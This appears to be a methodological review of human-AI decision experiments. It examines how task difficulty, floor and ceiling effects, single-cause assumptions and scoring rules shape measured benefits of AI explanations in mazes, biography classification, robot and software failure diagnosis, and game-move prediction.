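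In pilot studies, people found the exit 83.5% of the time unaided. The researchers set their simulated AI's accuracy close to that, at 80%, so that participants would have no reason to defer to the AI or to ignore it. But 83.5% is an average over all three maze sizes, so people working alone probably beat the AI on easy mazes and may well have done worse than it on hard ones.

Participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They received no feedback during the test. The hard mazes took longer, so the group given those saw 15 test mazes instead of 30.

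Before collecting data, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered their predictions. They expected overreliance without explanations to be lower on easy mazes than on medium ones. They also expected explanations to reduce overreliance on medium and hard mazes but make no difference on easy ones. They estimated each difference with a Bayesian model that allowed for variation between participants and between mazes, and called a difference notable if its 95% credible interval excluded zero. According to the model, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, since many are too large to be differences between proportions.

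| Comparison of overreliance | Difference | 95% interval | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium minus easy, no explanations | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 | 53 |
| Easy: without minus with explanations | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 1.2 |
| Medium: without minus with explanations | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 2.5 |
| Hard: without minus with explanations | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 5.7 |

On hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were almost six times as high without the coloured path as with it. Explanations also raised accuracy on hard mazes, although the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. The prediction for medium mazes failed, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much effort.

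### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by arguing that people weigh the effort of each strategy against its benefits. A person can accept the AI's suggestion, which takes no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake, or can engage with the task by solving the maze alone or checking the suggestion. Checking means solving most of the maze unless the explanation shows a coloured path, which the person can follow to see whether it crosses a wall. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the maze.

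A simple calculation shows what this implies. Suppose a correct answer is worth v to a participant and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every suggestion earns 0.8v on average, so careful work can add at most 0.2v. Leave aside the extra work of finding the true exit after catching an error. The participant will then engage only if the effort costs less than 0.2v, which gives three cases:

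- If solving the maze costs less than 0.2v, people engage with or without the explanation, and it changes nothing.
- If solving costs more than 0.2v but following the path costs less, the explanation turns people who would have copied the AI into people who check it.
- If even following the path costs more than 0.2v, people copy the AI either way.

On this account, explanations help with hard tasks only if they remain easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments did not meet this condition. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, reading the AI's written argument takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

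They tested the condition by replacing the coloured path with written directions (such as "left, up, right, up"), which give the same route but take more work to trace. Overreliance was higher with the written directions than with the coloured path, by 1.63 log-odds on both medium and hard mazes. In exploratory comparisons, people who read the directions did no better than people who saw no explanation, whatever the size of the maze, so difficulty alone was not enough to make an explanation useful.

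Making errors more obvious had the opposite effect. When 15 people saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall, none of them accepted a wrong exit. The researchers describe this as a search for a "floor effect", by which they mean a level of overreliance that no explanation could reduce further, and they found no such level. But the group saw only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, and zero acceptances out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of several per cent. A zero count also has no finite log-odds, which is why the model's estimate of the difference from the control condition was 41.7, with an interval from 5.1 to 153.8.

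Another experiment changed v by offering each of 114 people a bonus of one cent per correct answer on some hard mazes and 50 cents on others. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, careful work gains at most 0.2 cents per maze at the smaller bonus and 10 cents at the larger one. The larger bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93 log-odds (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). The coloured path again reduced overreliance on hard mazes, this time by 2.47 log-odds (1.72 to 3.36), which replicates the earlier result with new participants.

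### Whether the benefit really grows with difficulty

The experiments give good evidence that a coloured path reduces overreliance in hard mazes, but much weaker evidence that it helps less in easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues count their prediction of no difference in easy mazes as confirmed because the interval includes zero, but it runs up to 2.17 log-odds and so also includes the benefit of 1.74 they found in hard mazes. They analysed the hard mazes in a separate model and do not report a test of whether the benefit was larger in hard mazes than in easy ones. Treating the two estimates as independent and roughly normal gives a difference of 1.58, with an interval from about −0.6 to 3.7.

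A constant benefit would fit the data, since any value between 0.89 and 2.08 log-odds lies inside all three intervals. If people without explanations accept half of the wrong suggestions on medium mazes, the difference of 3.97 log-odds between medium and easy mazes implies that they accept only about 1.9% on easy ones. With a constant benefit of 1.3 log-odds, the coloured path would then reduce overreliance from 50% to 21% on medium mazes and from 1.9% to 0.5% on easy mazes. If the AI's six errors per participant were split evenly between the two sizes, each group saw about 255 wrong suggestions on easy mazes. The group without explanations would have accepted about five of them, and the group with the coloured path about one.

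Overreliance on easy mazes was therefore probably too close to its floor for the experiment to detect a benefit of this size. The interaction in the mazes may be removable, because a constant benefit on the log-odds scale could produce it. The comparison with written directions also suggests that the benefit may not grow much from medium to hard mazes. If written directions helped no more than having no explanation, the coloured path helped about equally on medium and hard mazes, and the prediction for medium mazes may have failed because there were too few observations.

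An experiment that measured the value of explanations in money gives better evidence that they are worth more on harder mazes. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with the coloured path for fewer credits. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the lower payment, until they could estimate how many credits a person would give up for the path. People gave up about 17 more credits on medium mazes than on easy ones (5 to 29). Each credit was also worth twice as much on medium mazes, so the difference in money was larger still. Because the experiment did not measure value through overreliance, overreliance near zero cannot compress the results. However, only 38 people took part in the comparison, and what they would pay for an explanation does not show how many errors it would have prevented.

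Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier registered two studies with similar predictions, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version five, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers stopped both studies early because the effects did not look large, and they do not report the values. They concluded that the hard version had been too easy, because people could skim five paragraphs for key words. In the hard version without explanations, at least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other described skimming, scanning or searching. These descriptions support the researchers' conclusion, but the researchers looked for them only after the effects had failed to look large. They then moved to mazes, partly because they could control difficulty by changing the maze size, so the later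 success may not carry over to tasks chosen for other reasons.

### Professions from short biographies

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) varied decision difficulty, their term for the difficulty that arises when several answers seem plausible. A large maze, by contrast, takes a lot of work but has one clear solution. In many real decisions, such as reading a medical image, cases take similar effort but differ in decision difficulty.

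The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple program trained on word counts suggested an answer. For 97 participants, the interface also highlighted the words that had most influenced the program for or against its suggestion. This is a feature-based explanation, because it shows which parts of the input mattered. The other 103 saw only the suggestion.

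To measure difficulty, the researchers used disagreement among participants working without AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.5 when 60% choose the same answer, and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography counts as easy even if nearly everyone agrees on the wrong profession.

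The analysis used 14 biographies that the program had misclassified. The easiest, with a score of 0.06, described a woman who had trained in elementary education and worked at an elementary school, but the program classified her as a professor. The hardest, at 0.61, described a movement therapist who had founded a centre for children with learning difficulties. Her recorded profession was teacher, but the program suggested psychologist. Each participant classified nine of these biographies alone. They then saw the other five with the program's wrong suggestions, mixed with 14 biographies that the program had classified correctly.

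Zhang and colleagues expected explanations to make no difference on easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones. Instead, explanations reduced overreliance on the easy decisions. The percentages below are calculated from the coefficients of their statistical models and describe a typical participant. The p-values are for the difference between the two groups with AI.

| Difficulty score | Biographies | Chose the AI's wrong answer without seeing it | With suggestion only | With suggestion and explanation | p |
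|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 3 | 4% | 21% | 13% | .141 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 8 | 26% | 48% | 43% | .21 |
| Above 0.5 | 3 | 52% | 74% | 77% | .585 |

None of the three differences is significant by itself, but in a model of all 14 biographies together, the effect of explanations depended significantly on difficulty (p = .039). The model's coefficients imply that explanations stop helping at a score of about 0.50, and only three biographies were harder than that. The possible increase in overreliance on the hardest items is a difference of three percentage points on three biographies, which could easily be due to chance.

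Results for accuracy on the same items are less clear, because the interaction between explanations and difficulty was not significant (p = .118). Explanations again seemed to help most on easy biographies, where accuracy was about 86% with them and 78% without. On the hardest biographies, accuracy was 20% with explanations and 18% without, so there was no sign of harm.

The statistical model also allowed for differences between participants, but the only differences it allowed for between biographies were their difficulty scores. Anything else unusual about the three easy biographies, such as an especially revealing highlighted word, could therefore look like an effect of easiness. Vasconcelos and colleagues did allow for variation between individual mazes.

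Another problem is that most of the apparent overreliance on the three hardest biographies was probably people's own opinion. Zhang and colleagues wanted items on which people would disagree with the program if left alone, so that agreement would show the program's influence. They selected the items with the help of 12 volunteers, but the main participants judged them differently. On these three biographies, about half chose the same wrong answer as the program without seeing the program's answer.

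Some of those opinions were also reasonable. One of the three biographies describes someone who was a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The person's recorded profession is psychologist, so a participant who accepted the suggestion "professor" counted as overrelying. No explanation of the program could have helped that participant see a mistake, so the hard biographies are a poor test of whether explanations help with difficult decisions that have a definite answer.

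### Why the two experiments differ

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps people reject bad advice only if they can use it to verify the advice. Someone who already recognises the woman in the first biography as a schoolteacher can see from the highlighted words what misled the program. Someone who cannot decide between teacher and psychologist has no answer of their own to check the highlights against, so they can see which words influenced the program but not whether those words were good evidence.

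A path through a maze gives a complete argument for the suggested exit, so a person who doesn't know where the exit is can still see when the path runs through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their paths differ from the highlighted image patches or phrases common in other research, which give only incomplete information about how a model works.

This difference could explain why the results seem to conflict. Large mazes are harder to solve, but checking the path remains fairly easy. Ambiguous biographies make the answer uncertain, and the highlights do little to resolve it, so checking the program is about as hard as making the decision. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, in which explaining how much each feature contributed improved people's reliance when they knew something about the task, but not when they knew less about it.

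The evidence supports only part of this explanation. The comparison of coloured paths and written directions shows that the effort of checking matters when the maze and the suggested route stay the same. Neither team tested the other half of the explanation. Testing it would require giving people a checkable argument about an ambiguous biography, or a list of influential squares in a maze. The two experiments also differed in subject matter, the AI's accuracy and whether participants received feedback during practice, and any of these differences might have affected how people used the explanations.

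The benefit on easy biographies is also hard to reconcile with the cost-benefit account. People working alone almost never chose the program's wrong answer, so the decision took them little effort. Yet they accepted that answer 21% of the time when they saw it as a suggestion. If people engage whenever doing so takes little effort, they should have rejected it. Perhaps some participants stopped reading carefully once they had a suggestion, and the highlighted words drew their attention back to the text, but neither experiment can confirm this.

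"Easy" also meant something different in each experiment. Overreliance on easy mazes was close to its floor, so explanations could barely reduce it, but on easy biographies it was 21%, which left room for a reduction. Part of the contradiction may therefore come from a floor effect, which could have hidden an equal benefit of explanations on the easy mazes.

A bounded scale cannot so easily produce the pattern within the biographies. If explanations had a constant benefit in log-odds, the difference would be largest on the medium items, where overreliance is near 50%. The estimated difference was larger on the easy items, where the scale compresses it. A constant benefit also would not become harmful on the hardest items. If the effect truly reversed direction, no monotonic change of scale could remove the interaction, but the data do not establish a reversal. Chance and the choice of biographies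 are more plausible alternatives than a ceiling or floor.

### Evidence from other tasks

Explanations did not help on a hard task in another set of results from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where people were right only 37.0% of the time unaided. The AI's prediction improved their accuracy significantly, but adding an explanation brought no further gain (p = .960). Accuracy remained at 48.8%, though confidence rose (p = .010).

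In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) also found no benefit from explanations when 1,200 people tried to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. Participants classified ten photographs alone, ten with help from an image-recognition network and ten more alone. They were more accurate with the network's help, but those who also saw explanations did about as well as those who saw only its prediction. Participants were no more accurate on the last ten photographs than on the first ten, so the explanations had apparently taught them little about bees.

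Each set of ten photographs had five "easy" and five "hard" ones. The researchers called a photograph hard if the network gave the correct species a probability below 80%. A person might find such a photograph easy, so the experiment cannot show how the value of explanations depends on how hard a photograph is for people.

In the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, the type of explanation may have affected how often people agreed with the network when it was wrong. People who saw the network's prediction and confidence agreed with it 52% of the time. Agreement was 48% and 45% with two kinds of explanation that marked visual concepts as relevant or irrelevant. It was 63% and 69% with two others that showed similar photographs from the training data that the network had classified in the same way. The paper reports no significance tests for these differences. However, someone who cannot tell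 the species apart may well find three similar-looking bees convincing even when the network has named the wrong species, which fits the idea that people need some independent way to check an explanation.

In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that supply information people lack. Players searched for treasure on 24 maps but could see only the area around them. Fifty played without help, and 150 received directions written by people who had seen the whole map. The directions shortened routes by about 7.7 steps on average, although the savings varied between maps. Some of this variation may arise because some maps left less room for improvement, since directions cannot make a route shorter than the shortest path.

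The researchers measured the difficulty of the maps instead of assigning it. The experiment also does not test overreliance, because players had no AI suggestion to accept or reject. But the results suggest that some explanations may work better than others on harder problems. On difficult maps, people gave lower helpfulness ratings to directions that listed only what to do, but still gave high ratings to directions that also described where the treasure was. A player who misses one turn can no longer follow a list of turns, but can still head for the top-left corner if the directions say the treasure is there.

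## Test failures with only one cause

The difficulty of a diagnosis task depends partly on how many things can be wrong at once. Experimenters can simplify the task by giving each test failure exactly one cause, which is called the single-failure assumption. This makes answers easy to score, but the task may become so easy that people need no explanation, or the explanation may state the answer.

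### Six possible answers or 63

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), an earlier and smaller version of the robot study, lists six reasons why the robot that carries milk to the counter can fail. The object may be too far away, too close to other objects, hidden from view or absent, or the robot may be lost or have faulty motors.

If exactly one of these causes is present, a participant chooses among six answers, and a random guess is right one time in six. If any combination is possible, there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 answers, because each cause is either present or absent and at least one must be present. The real number is somewhat lower, since an absent carton cannot also be hidden behind a box. A random guess is then right only roughly one time in 63.

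The single-cause assumption also saves people work. If they know there is only one cause, they can stop at the first one they find, and they can infer the sixth after ruling out the other five, even if they see no sign of it. If they check the causes in random order, they need 3.3 checks on average. In a compound failure, which has two or more causes, finding one does not rule out the rest, so a careful person has to check nearly all of them. In a real kitchen, someone who stops early may move the box that hides the carton and then discover that the robot also can't reach the carton.

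In Das and colleagues' larger study, each cause occurred once among the six failures that everyone diagnosed unaided and twice among the twelve that followed. This gave participants another clue, since anyone who noticed the pattern could rule out causes that had already come up once in the first set or twice in the second.

### Visible and hidden causes

Whether single-cause failures produce a ceiling effect depends on whether people can see the cause. Suppose people without explanations spot a visible cause, such as a box in front of the carton, 90% of the time. With one cause per failure they score 90%, so an explanation can add at most ten points. An explanation worth 0.8 log-odds, as in the earlier worked example, raises their score to 95.2%. Now suppose each failure has two such causes, people spot them independently, and an answer counts only if it names both. People score 81% without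 explanations and 90.7% with them, so the gain grows from 5.2 points to 9.7.

Extra causes do not help if each one is hard to find. If people spot each cause only 30% of the time, the same explanation raises their score from 30% to 48.8% on single failures and from 9% to 23.8% on compound ones. The gain is smaller on compound failures, at 14.8 points instead of 18.8, because scores on them start closer to the floor.

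When the cause of a failure is hidden, an experiment may greatly overstate how much explanations improve people's understanding. An onlooker usually cannot see that the robot's motors are malfunctioning, so people without explanations have to guess or reason by elimination. People who read that the motors are malfunctioning can choose the right answer by matching words, without understanding anything about the robot.

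How much of the answer an explanation reveals depends on its wording. In a 2020 experiment, Das and colleagues showed some participants sentences that named only the failed action, such as "Could not detect the desired object". This left two possible causes, an absent object or a hidden one. Other participants read sentences that also gave the cause. All 45 participants were asked which action had failed and how to fix the problem. Both kinds of sentence improved answers about the failed action, as expected, since both stated it.

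### A benefit despite single causes

In the larger robot study, Das and colleagues found a benefit from explanations even though each failure had only one cause and one remedy. They analysed 70 people after excluding ten with perfect baseline scores, with 13 to 15 people in each of five groups. Four of the groups read explanations, which named the failed action alone, with the context, with the last action the robot had completed, or with both.

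Context helped people name the cause significantly more than either no explanation (p = .0012) or sentences about only the robot's actions (p = .014). The evidence that it helped them choose the right remedy was weaker. Context helped compared with no explanation (p = .007), but the overall test across conditions was not significant.

We would expect this pattern if the sentences gave away the answer. Someone who reads "The object is hidden from view" is told the cause but still has to work out the remedy. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Das and colleagues did not test whether context helped more with causes than with remedies.

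Das and colleagues also analysed visible failures separately from failures in the robot's hardware or software, which onlookers could not see. Explanations affected how much people improved at naming the cause for both visible failures (p = .01) and hidden ones (p = .003), so the control group cannot have been at ceiling on the visible failures. Perhaps people could recognise visible causes only if they knew what to look for. For example, an onlooker can see how far away the carton is without knowing how far the robot's arm reaches. They conclude that explanations with both context and history are especially valuable for hidden causes, but report no direct test of whether the benefit was larger for these than for visible ones.

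A ceiling may also have hidden a difference between two kinds of explanation. Das and colleagues compared scripted sentences with sentences generated by a neural network in a second experiment with 41 people. People who read the generated sentences improved more at naming causes than people without explanations, and did not differ significantly from people who read the scripted ones (p = .97). The researchers concluded that the generated explanations were just as effective. But a correct sentence of either kind named the failure's only cause, so both groups may have scored close to the maximum. The groups also had only 12 to 15 people each, so the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

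A stricter test of understanding would remove the explanations and present new failures, as Chiaburu and colleagues did with photographs of bees. If people had learned from the explanations how the robot works, they should still diagnose the new failures better than the control group.

### Adding compound failures

In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, Das and Chernova (2021) included compound failures in a follow-up study. The 90 participants saw pictures of household scenes in which a robot could not pick up an object. Some failures had a single spatial cause, such as a newspaper on top of a credit card, some had several spatial causes, and others came from a property of the object, such as the fragility of a vase. Participants diagnosed 16 failures without explanations and then 16 different ones, and could select more than one cause for each failure.

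Six groups of 15 people took part. One received no explanations, and another read context-based sentences like those in the earlier study. The other four read sentences built from a scene graph, which describes a picture as a set of objects and the relations between them. An unranked explanation listed every relation that involved the wanted object, while a ranked explanation listed only those most relevant to the failure. Each kind had one version that used the true relations in the picture and another that used relations predicted by a neural network.

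Across all failures, both versions of the ranked explanations improved identification more than the other four conditions did (p < .001). On compound failures, only the ranked explanations with the true relations improved identification significantly. Irrelevant details in the unranked explanations may have made the causes hard to find.

The ranked explanations from the neural network could go wrong in more ways. The network classified 84.9% of relations correctly, so if its errors were independent, it would get two relations right about 72% of the time. Both causes also had to tie for first in the ranking, or the sentence would mention only one of them.

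An explanation can mislead people when the system behind it recognises too few causes. For example, the context-based sentences could include only single spatial causes, so they could not include a vase's fragility. Das and Chernova report that these sentences harmed people's understanding of failures caused by an object's properties.

All six groups, including the one without explanations, improved strongly on compound failures from the first half of the study to the second. Das and Chernova suggest that causes may have been easier to see in the later pictures. They see this as a reason to compare improvements instead of final scores.

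However, subtracting the earlier scores does not correct for a ceiling effect. Suppose people solve 50% of the earlier failures, and the later ones are easier by 1.5 log-odds. On the later failures, people would score 81.8% without explanations and 90.9% with an explanation that adds 0.8 log-odds. The two groups' improvements would differ by 9.1 points, compared with 19.0 if both halves had been equally hard. Easier pictures may therefore have hidden some benefit of the other explanations. To separate the effects of practice and difficulty, the researchers could have shown half of each group the two sets of pictures in the opposite order.

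### Scoring an incomplete diagnosis

Suppose a carton is both hidden and too far away, and a participant names only "hidden". Recall is the share of the true causes that the participant names, which is one of two, or 0.5. Precision is the share of the named causes that are true, which is 1. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, the participant's F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. But if the experimenter assumes a single cause and lists only "hidden" in the answer key, the same answer gets an F1 of 1.

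| Causes the participant names | Recall | F1 | F1 if the key lists only "hidden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Hidden, too far away | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Hidden, robot lost | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| All six | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

With the incomplete key, a participant who finds both causes scores lower than one who stops at the first. An explanation that helped people find the second cause would therefore appear to make them perform worse. With the complete key, a control group that names only one true cause scores 0.67, so a helpful explanation can still raise the score.

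Das and Chernova scored compound failures by recall and the others by F1, because they considered missed causes the more important error when a failure had several. But recall does not penalise wrong answers, so someone who ticks every option gets full marks. If participants in every group ticked more boxes as the session went on, their recall on compound failures would have risen even if they understood the failures no better. This could also be why all six groups improved.

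The results for single and compound failures are not directly comparable because the two kinds of failure were scored differently and appeared in different pictures. No study appears to vary the number of causes while holding everything else fixed. Such a study could show the same kitchen with the carton hidden, with the carton out of reach, and with both problems, using the same answer options and scoring each time. Without such a study, the claim that single causes make diagnosis too easy rests mainly on reasoning about the task, not on experimental evidence.

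### A similar assumption in software debugging

*Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization*, by Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, measures how three common assumptions affect the scores of fault-localisation tools, which rank the lines of a faulty program by how likely each is to be responsible. Two of these assumptions have counterparts in explanation experiments. The first is that a bug has a single fault location, so a tool gets full credit for finding one of several faulty places. The second, called perfect bug understanding, is that a developer who sees one faulty line understands the whole bug, so researchers count only the lines the developer must inspect before reaching the first faulty one.

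One of their examples is a program that converts marks into grades and wrongly gives an A to students whose marks fall exactly on certain grade boundaries. To fix it, a developer has to correct a comparison in three places. Under the single-location assumption, identifying any one of the three counts as a complete diagnosis, although correcting only that one would leave the other boundaries wrong.

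Soremekun and colleagues examined 63 papers published between 2017 and mid-2022 and found each of these two assumptions in almost half of the experiments to which it could apply. They then scored 19 techniques with and without each assumption, where the score was 1 minus the share of the program a developer would have to inspect. On 51 bugs with several separate locations, the average score was 0.853 when finding one location was enough and 0.736 when a technique had to find them all. The assumption therefore inflated the score by about 16%. It had a larger effect on the apparent workload, which was 15% of the program with the assumption and 26% without it.

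Soremekun and colleagues also showed 76 developers pairs of diagnoses, and 83% preferred the one listing all the locations to the one listing a single location. Yet half of the developers rated the single-location assumption the most realistic of the three, and only 51 of the 352 bugs in the researchers' collection had several separate locations. Failures with one cause may be common enough to include in a test, even if a test should not consist entirely of them.

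The parallel with the robot studies is only partial, because Soremekun and colleagues changed what counted as a complete diagnosis, not how many causes a bug had. The three wrong comparisons in the grading program could all come from one misunderstanding about boundaries.

Perfect bug understanding, the assumption that developers will recognise a fault when they see the faulty code, resembles the assumption that a participant who copies the cause from a sentence has understood the failure. Rößler, in *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?*, cites a user study by Parnin and Orso in which developers needed some context or explanation before they could recognise a fault in the code. They also fixed the same bug in different places. Rößler argues that a bug has no single "right" location. If so, even a longer answer key may mark reasonable answers wrong.

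### Realistic failures without an answer key

A correct diagnosis is harder to define in multi-agent systems, where several AI agents divide a task between them. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that summarises such a system's plans, actions and detailed operations. The researchers chose four failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system whose agents search the web, read files and write code. Each of 12 developers spent up to 20 minutes diagnosing one run with the interface and another with chronological logs. The researchers had not planted the failures, and a run could contain any number of them.

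Developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with the interface and 2.25 with the logs (p < .05). Participants could report any number of failures, so the study avoided the ceiling of a single-cause test. But readers cannot tell from the count whether the reported failures were real. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to provide a correct answer for judging the diagnoses, so they instead asked developers to support each diagnosis with evidence and explain how they would address the failure.

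Three developers examined each run under each condition. With the interface, all three found 58% of the failures that any of them reported, compared with 20% with the logs. However, agreement does not guarantee correctness. The interface marks which plans, actions and operations succeeded or failed, so developers may have agreed because the same marks drew their attention. Their average confidence was also higher with the interface, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.42, but without known correct answers we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

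Some researchers use a convention to settle on a single cause. *DCFA* (2026) defines failure attribution as the search for a "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the overall failure, and contrasts this with TRAIL, which identifies all errors. The convention is awkward for some compound failures. If a carton is both hidden and out of reach, correcting either problem alone leaves the robot stuck, so neither is decisive. If a failure occurs only when two mistakes coincide, correcting either would prevent it, and the earlier one counts as decisive only because it came first.

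People also disagree about which error was decisive. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently named one responsible agent and one decisive step in each failed run. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They then discussed uncertain cases until all three agreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports disagreement among experts, and argues that a failure can have several plausible explanations instead of one definite root cause. If so, even an excellent diagnostician may disagree with the answer key on some runs, so the best achievable score may be well below 100%.

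Researchers can partly avoid this problem by having people attempt a repair and recording whether it works. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) studied people who filled a shelf together with a robot and helped it when it failed. Whether people resolved a failure depended on its type as well as the level of explanation, so researchers who score repairs still need failures of suitable difficulty. Repairs can also take a long time to test, which is why Sheng and colleagues did not ask developers to try theirs.

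## Prediction tasks with too many possible answers

Six possible causes of a robot's failure can combine into as many as 63 diagnoses, and a prediction task can have far more possible answers. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) give the example of the strategy game StarCraft, in which a DeepMind program had about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step on average. If an experimenter asked people to predict the program's next action and accepted only one answer as correct, almost everyone would fail, with or without an explanation.

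### How extra options push scores towards the floor

Suppose an explanation lets people rule out half of a program's possible actions, and they guess among the rest. With four actions, accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, and by the sample-size formula used earlier, an experiment needs about 55 people per group to detect the gain. With 36 actions, accuracy rises from 2.8% to 5.6%, and the experiment needs about 810 people per group. The explanation is equally informative in both cases, but under right-or-wrong scoring, people get no credit for narrowing the choice unless they guess the right answer.

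The number of options determines only how well someone would score by guessing at random, and difficulty also depends on the situation. In a board game, people who know the rules will expect a program to make a winning move if it has one, even if 30 other squares are free. When several moves are about equally good, people may narrow the choice to those moves and still not pick the one the program makes. A test can therefore have some items at ceiling and others at floor, even though every item offers the same options.

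### Four predictions in a board game

This happened to Koujalgi and colleagues in an experiment with 86 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science. The game was noughts and crosses on a nine-by-four board, where a player needs four in a row to win. A neural network estimated the chances of winning, losing and drawing for each square. The agent, the program that chose the moves, valued each square at its chance of winning minus its chance of losing.

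Three charts explained the agent's moves by showing these values for all 36 squares. One showed how the values changed from move to move, one placed each square's values at its position on the board, and one sorted the squares from best to worst. The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight conditions: no chart, each chart alone, each pair of charts, and all three. Participants watched the agent play three games, then predicted four of its moves by choosing a column and a row. They could consult the charts for earlier moves but not for the move they were predicting.

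Ten people got the first prediction right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. With right-or-wrong scoring, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups. On each of the second and third predictions, at least five of the eight groups must have had no correct answers. On the fourth, only six people were wrong, so at least two groups must have had perfect scores. Average accuracy over all four predictions was 28%, but 80 of the 96 correct answers came from the fourth, so the average doesn't show how close scores on each prediction were to the floor or ceiling.

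The paper gives the number of possible moves as 36 in some places and 144 in others. The correct number is 36, one for each square. The 144 comes from multiplying the number of squares by four, the number in a row needed to win, but that rule does not create extra moves. The paper also reports that 89.5% of people got the fourth prediction right, which would be 77 people instead of 80. Either figure is close to the ceiling.

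### Formulas for partial credit

Right-or-wrong scoring treats someone who picks the agent's second-best square the same as someone who picks its thirteenth-best. Koujalgi and colleagues propose partial credit, which grades how wrong an answer is, and they take the grades from the agent's own estimates. Let â be the action the agent chose and a the action a person predicted. V is the value the agent gives an action, and R is the action's rank, with 1 for the best. Two of the measures are:

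Loss in value: LV = V(â) − V(a)

Loss in rank: LR = R(a) − R(â)

(The paper prints the two ranks in the opposite order, which would make the losses negative, but the losses it reports are positive.)

Discretized loss in rank sorts the rank losses into a few grades, using a function D that the researcher chooses:

DLR = D(LR)

For the board game, the agent's top four squares earned an A, the next four a B, the next four a C and the next four a D. All the others earned an F.

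In Four Towers, for example, a game with only four actions, the agent valued the actions at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points at its first decision. The researchers did not use grades for so few options, but suppose either of the top two actions earns a pass.

| Person predicts the agent's | Value | Right or wrong | Loss in value | Loss in rank | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 31 | Right | 0 | 0 | Pass |
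| Second choice | −28 | Wrong | 59 | 1 | Pass |
| Third choice | −284 | Wrong | 315 | 2 | Fail |
| Fourth choice | −313 | Wrong | 344 | 3 | Fail |

Loss in value shows that the second choice was a much nearer miss than the third. Loss in rank treats the steps from first to second and from second to third as equal, although the latter is more than four times as large in points. The grade discards even more detail and is the same for a correct answer and a near miss.

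Values also show how close a decision was. In the board game, the agent's best two squares differed by only 0.011 at the first prediction and by 0.043 at the second, on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who names the second-best square is off by one rank in both cases, but at the first prediction even someone who understood the agent well could easily have made that mistake.

The fourth measure, modified rank-biased overlap, compares two ranked lists. One is the agent's ranking of the actions, and the other ranks them by how many people in a group predicted each one. Let S be the shorter list and T the longer one, with k entries, and let S_d and T_d be their first d entries. Then:

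mRBO = p^k × |S_k ∩ T_k| / |S| + ((1 − p)/p) × Σ p^d × |S_d ∩ T_d| / min(|S|, d)

The sum runs from d = 1 to k. Each fraction is the overlap between the tops of the two lists, and p, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to overlap further down. The score is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they agree fully.

The researchers modified an existing measure because it penalised groups for agreeing. Everyone in one group got the fourth prediction right, so the group's list had only one entry. The original measure kept dividing the overlap by d after the list ended, so this group scored 0.57. The group without explanations scored 0.65, even though some of its votes went to the agent's third choice. Under the modified measure, the two groups score 1.000 and 0.955.

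The new version can give a high score to a group in which nobody was right. The published scores fit p = 0.9, and with that setting a group whose members all named the agent's second choice would score 0.9. The measure also produces only one score per group, which leaves out the variation between participants that a standard significance test needs. Koujalgi and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead ask each participant to rank several moves.

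### What partial credit changed

| Prediction | Correct out of 86 | Right-or-wrong scores | Letter grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Near the floor | Spread out |
| 2 | 3 | At the floor | Near the ceiling |
| 3 | 3 | At the floor | Near the ceiling |
| 4 | 80 | Near the ceiling | Near the ceiling |

On the second prediction, 62% of participants chose the same square. The agent did not take that square but ranked it among its top four, so all of these participants' answers moved from "wrong" to an A. Scores on the third prediction also moved from the floor to the ceiling, so both items remained useless for comparing groups.

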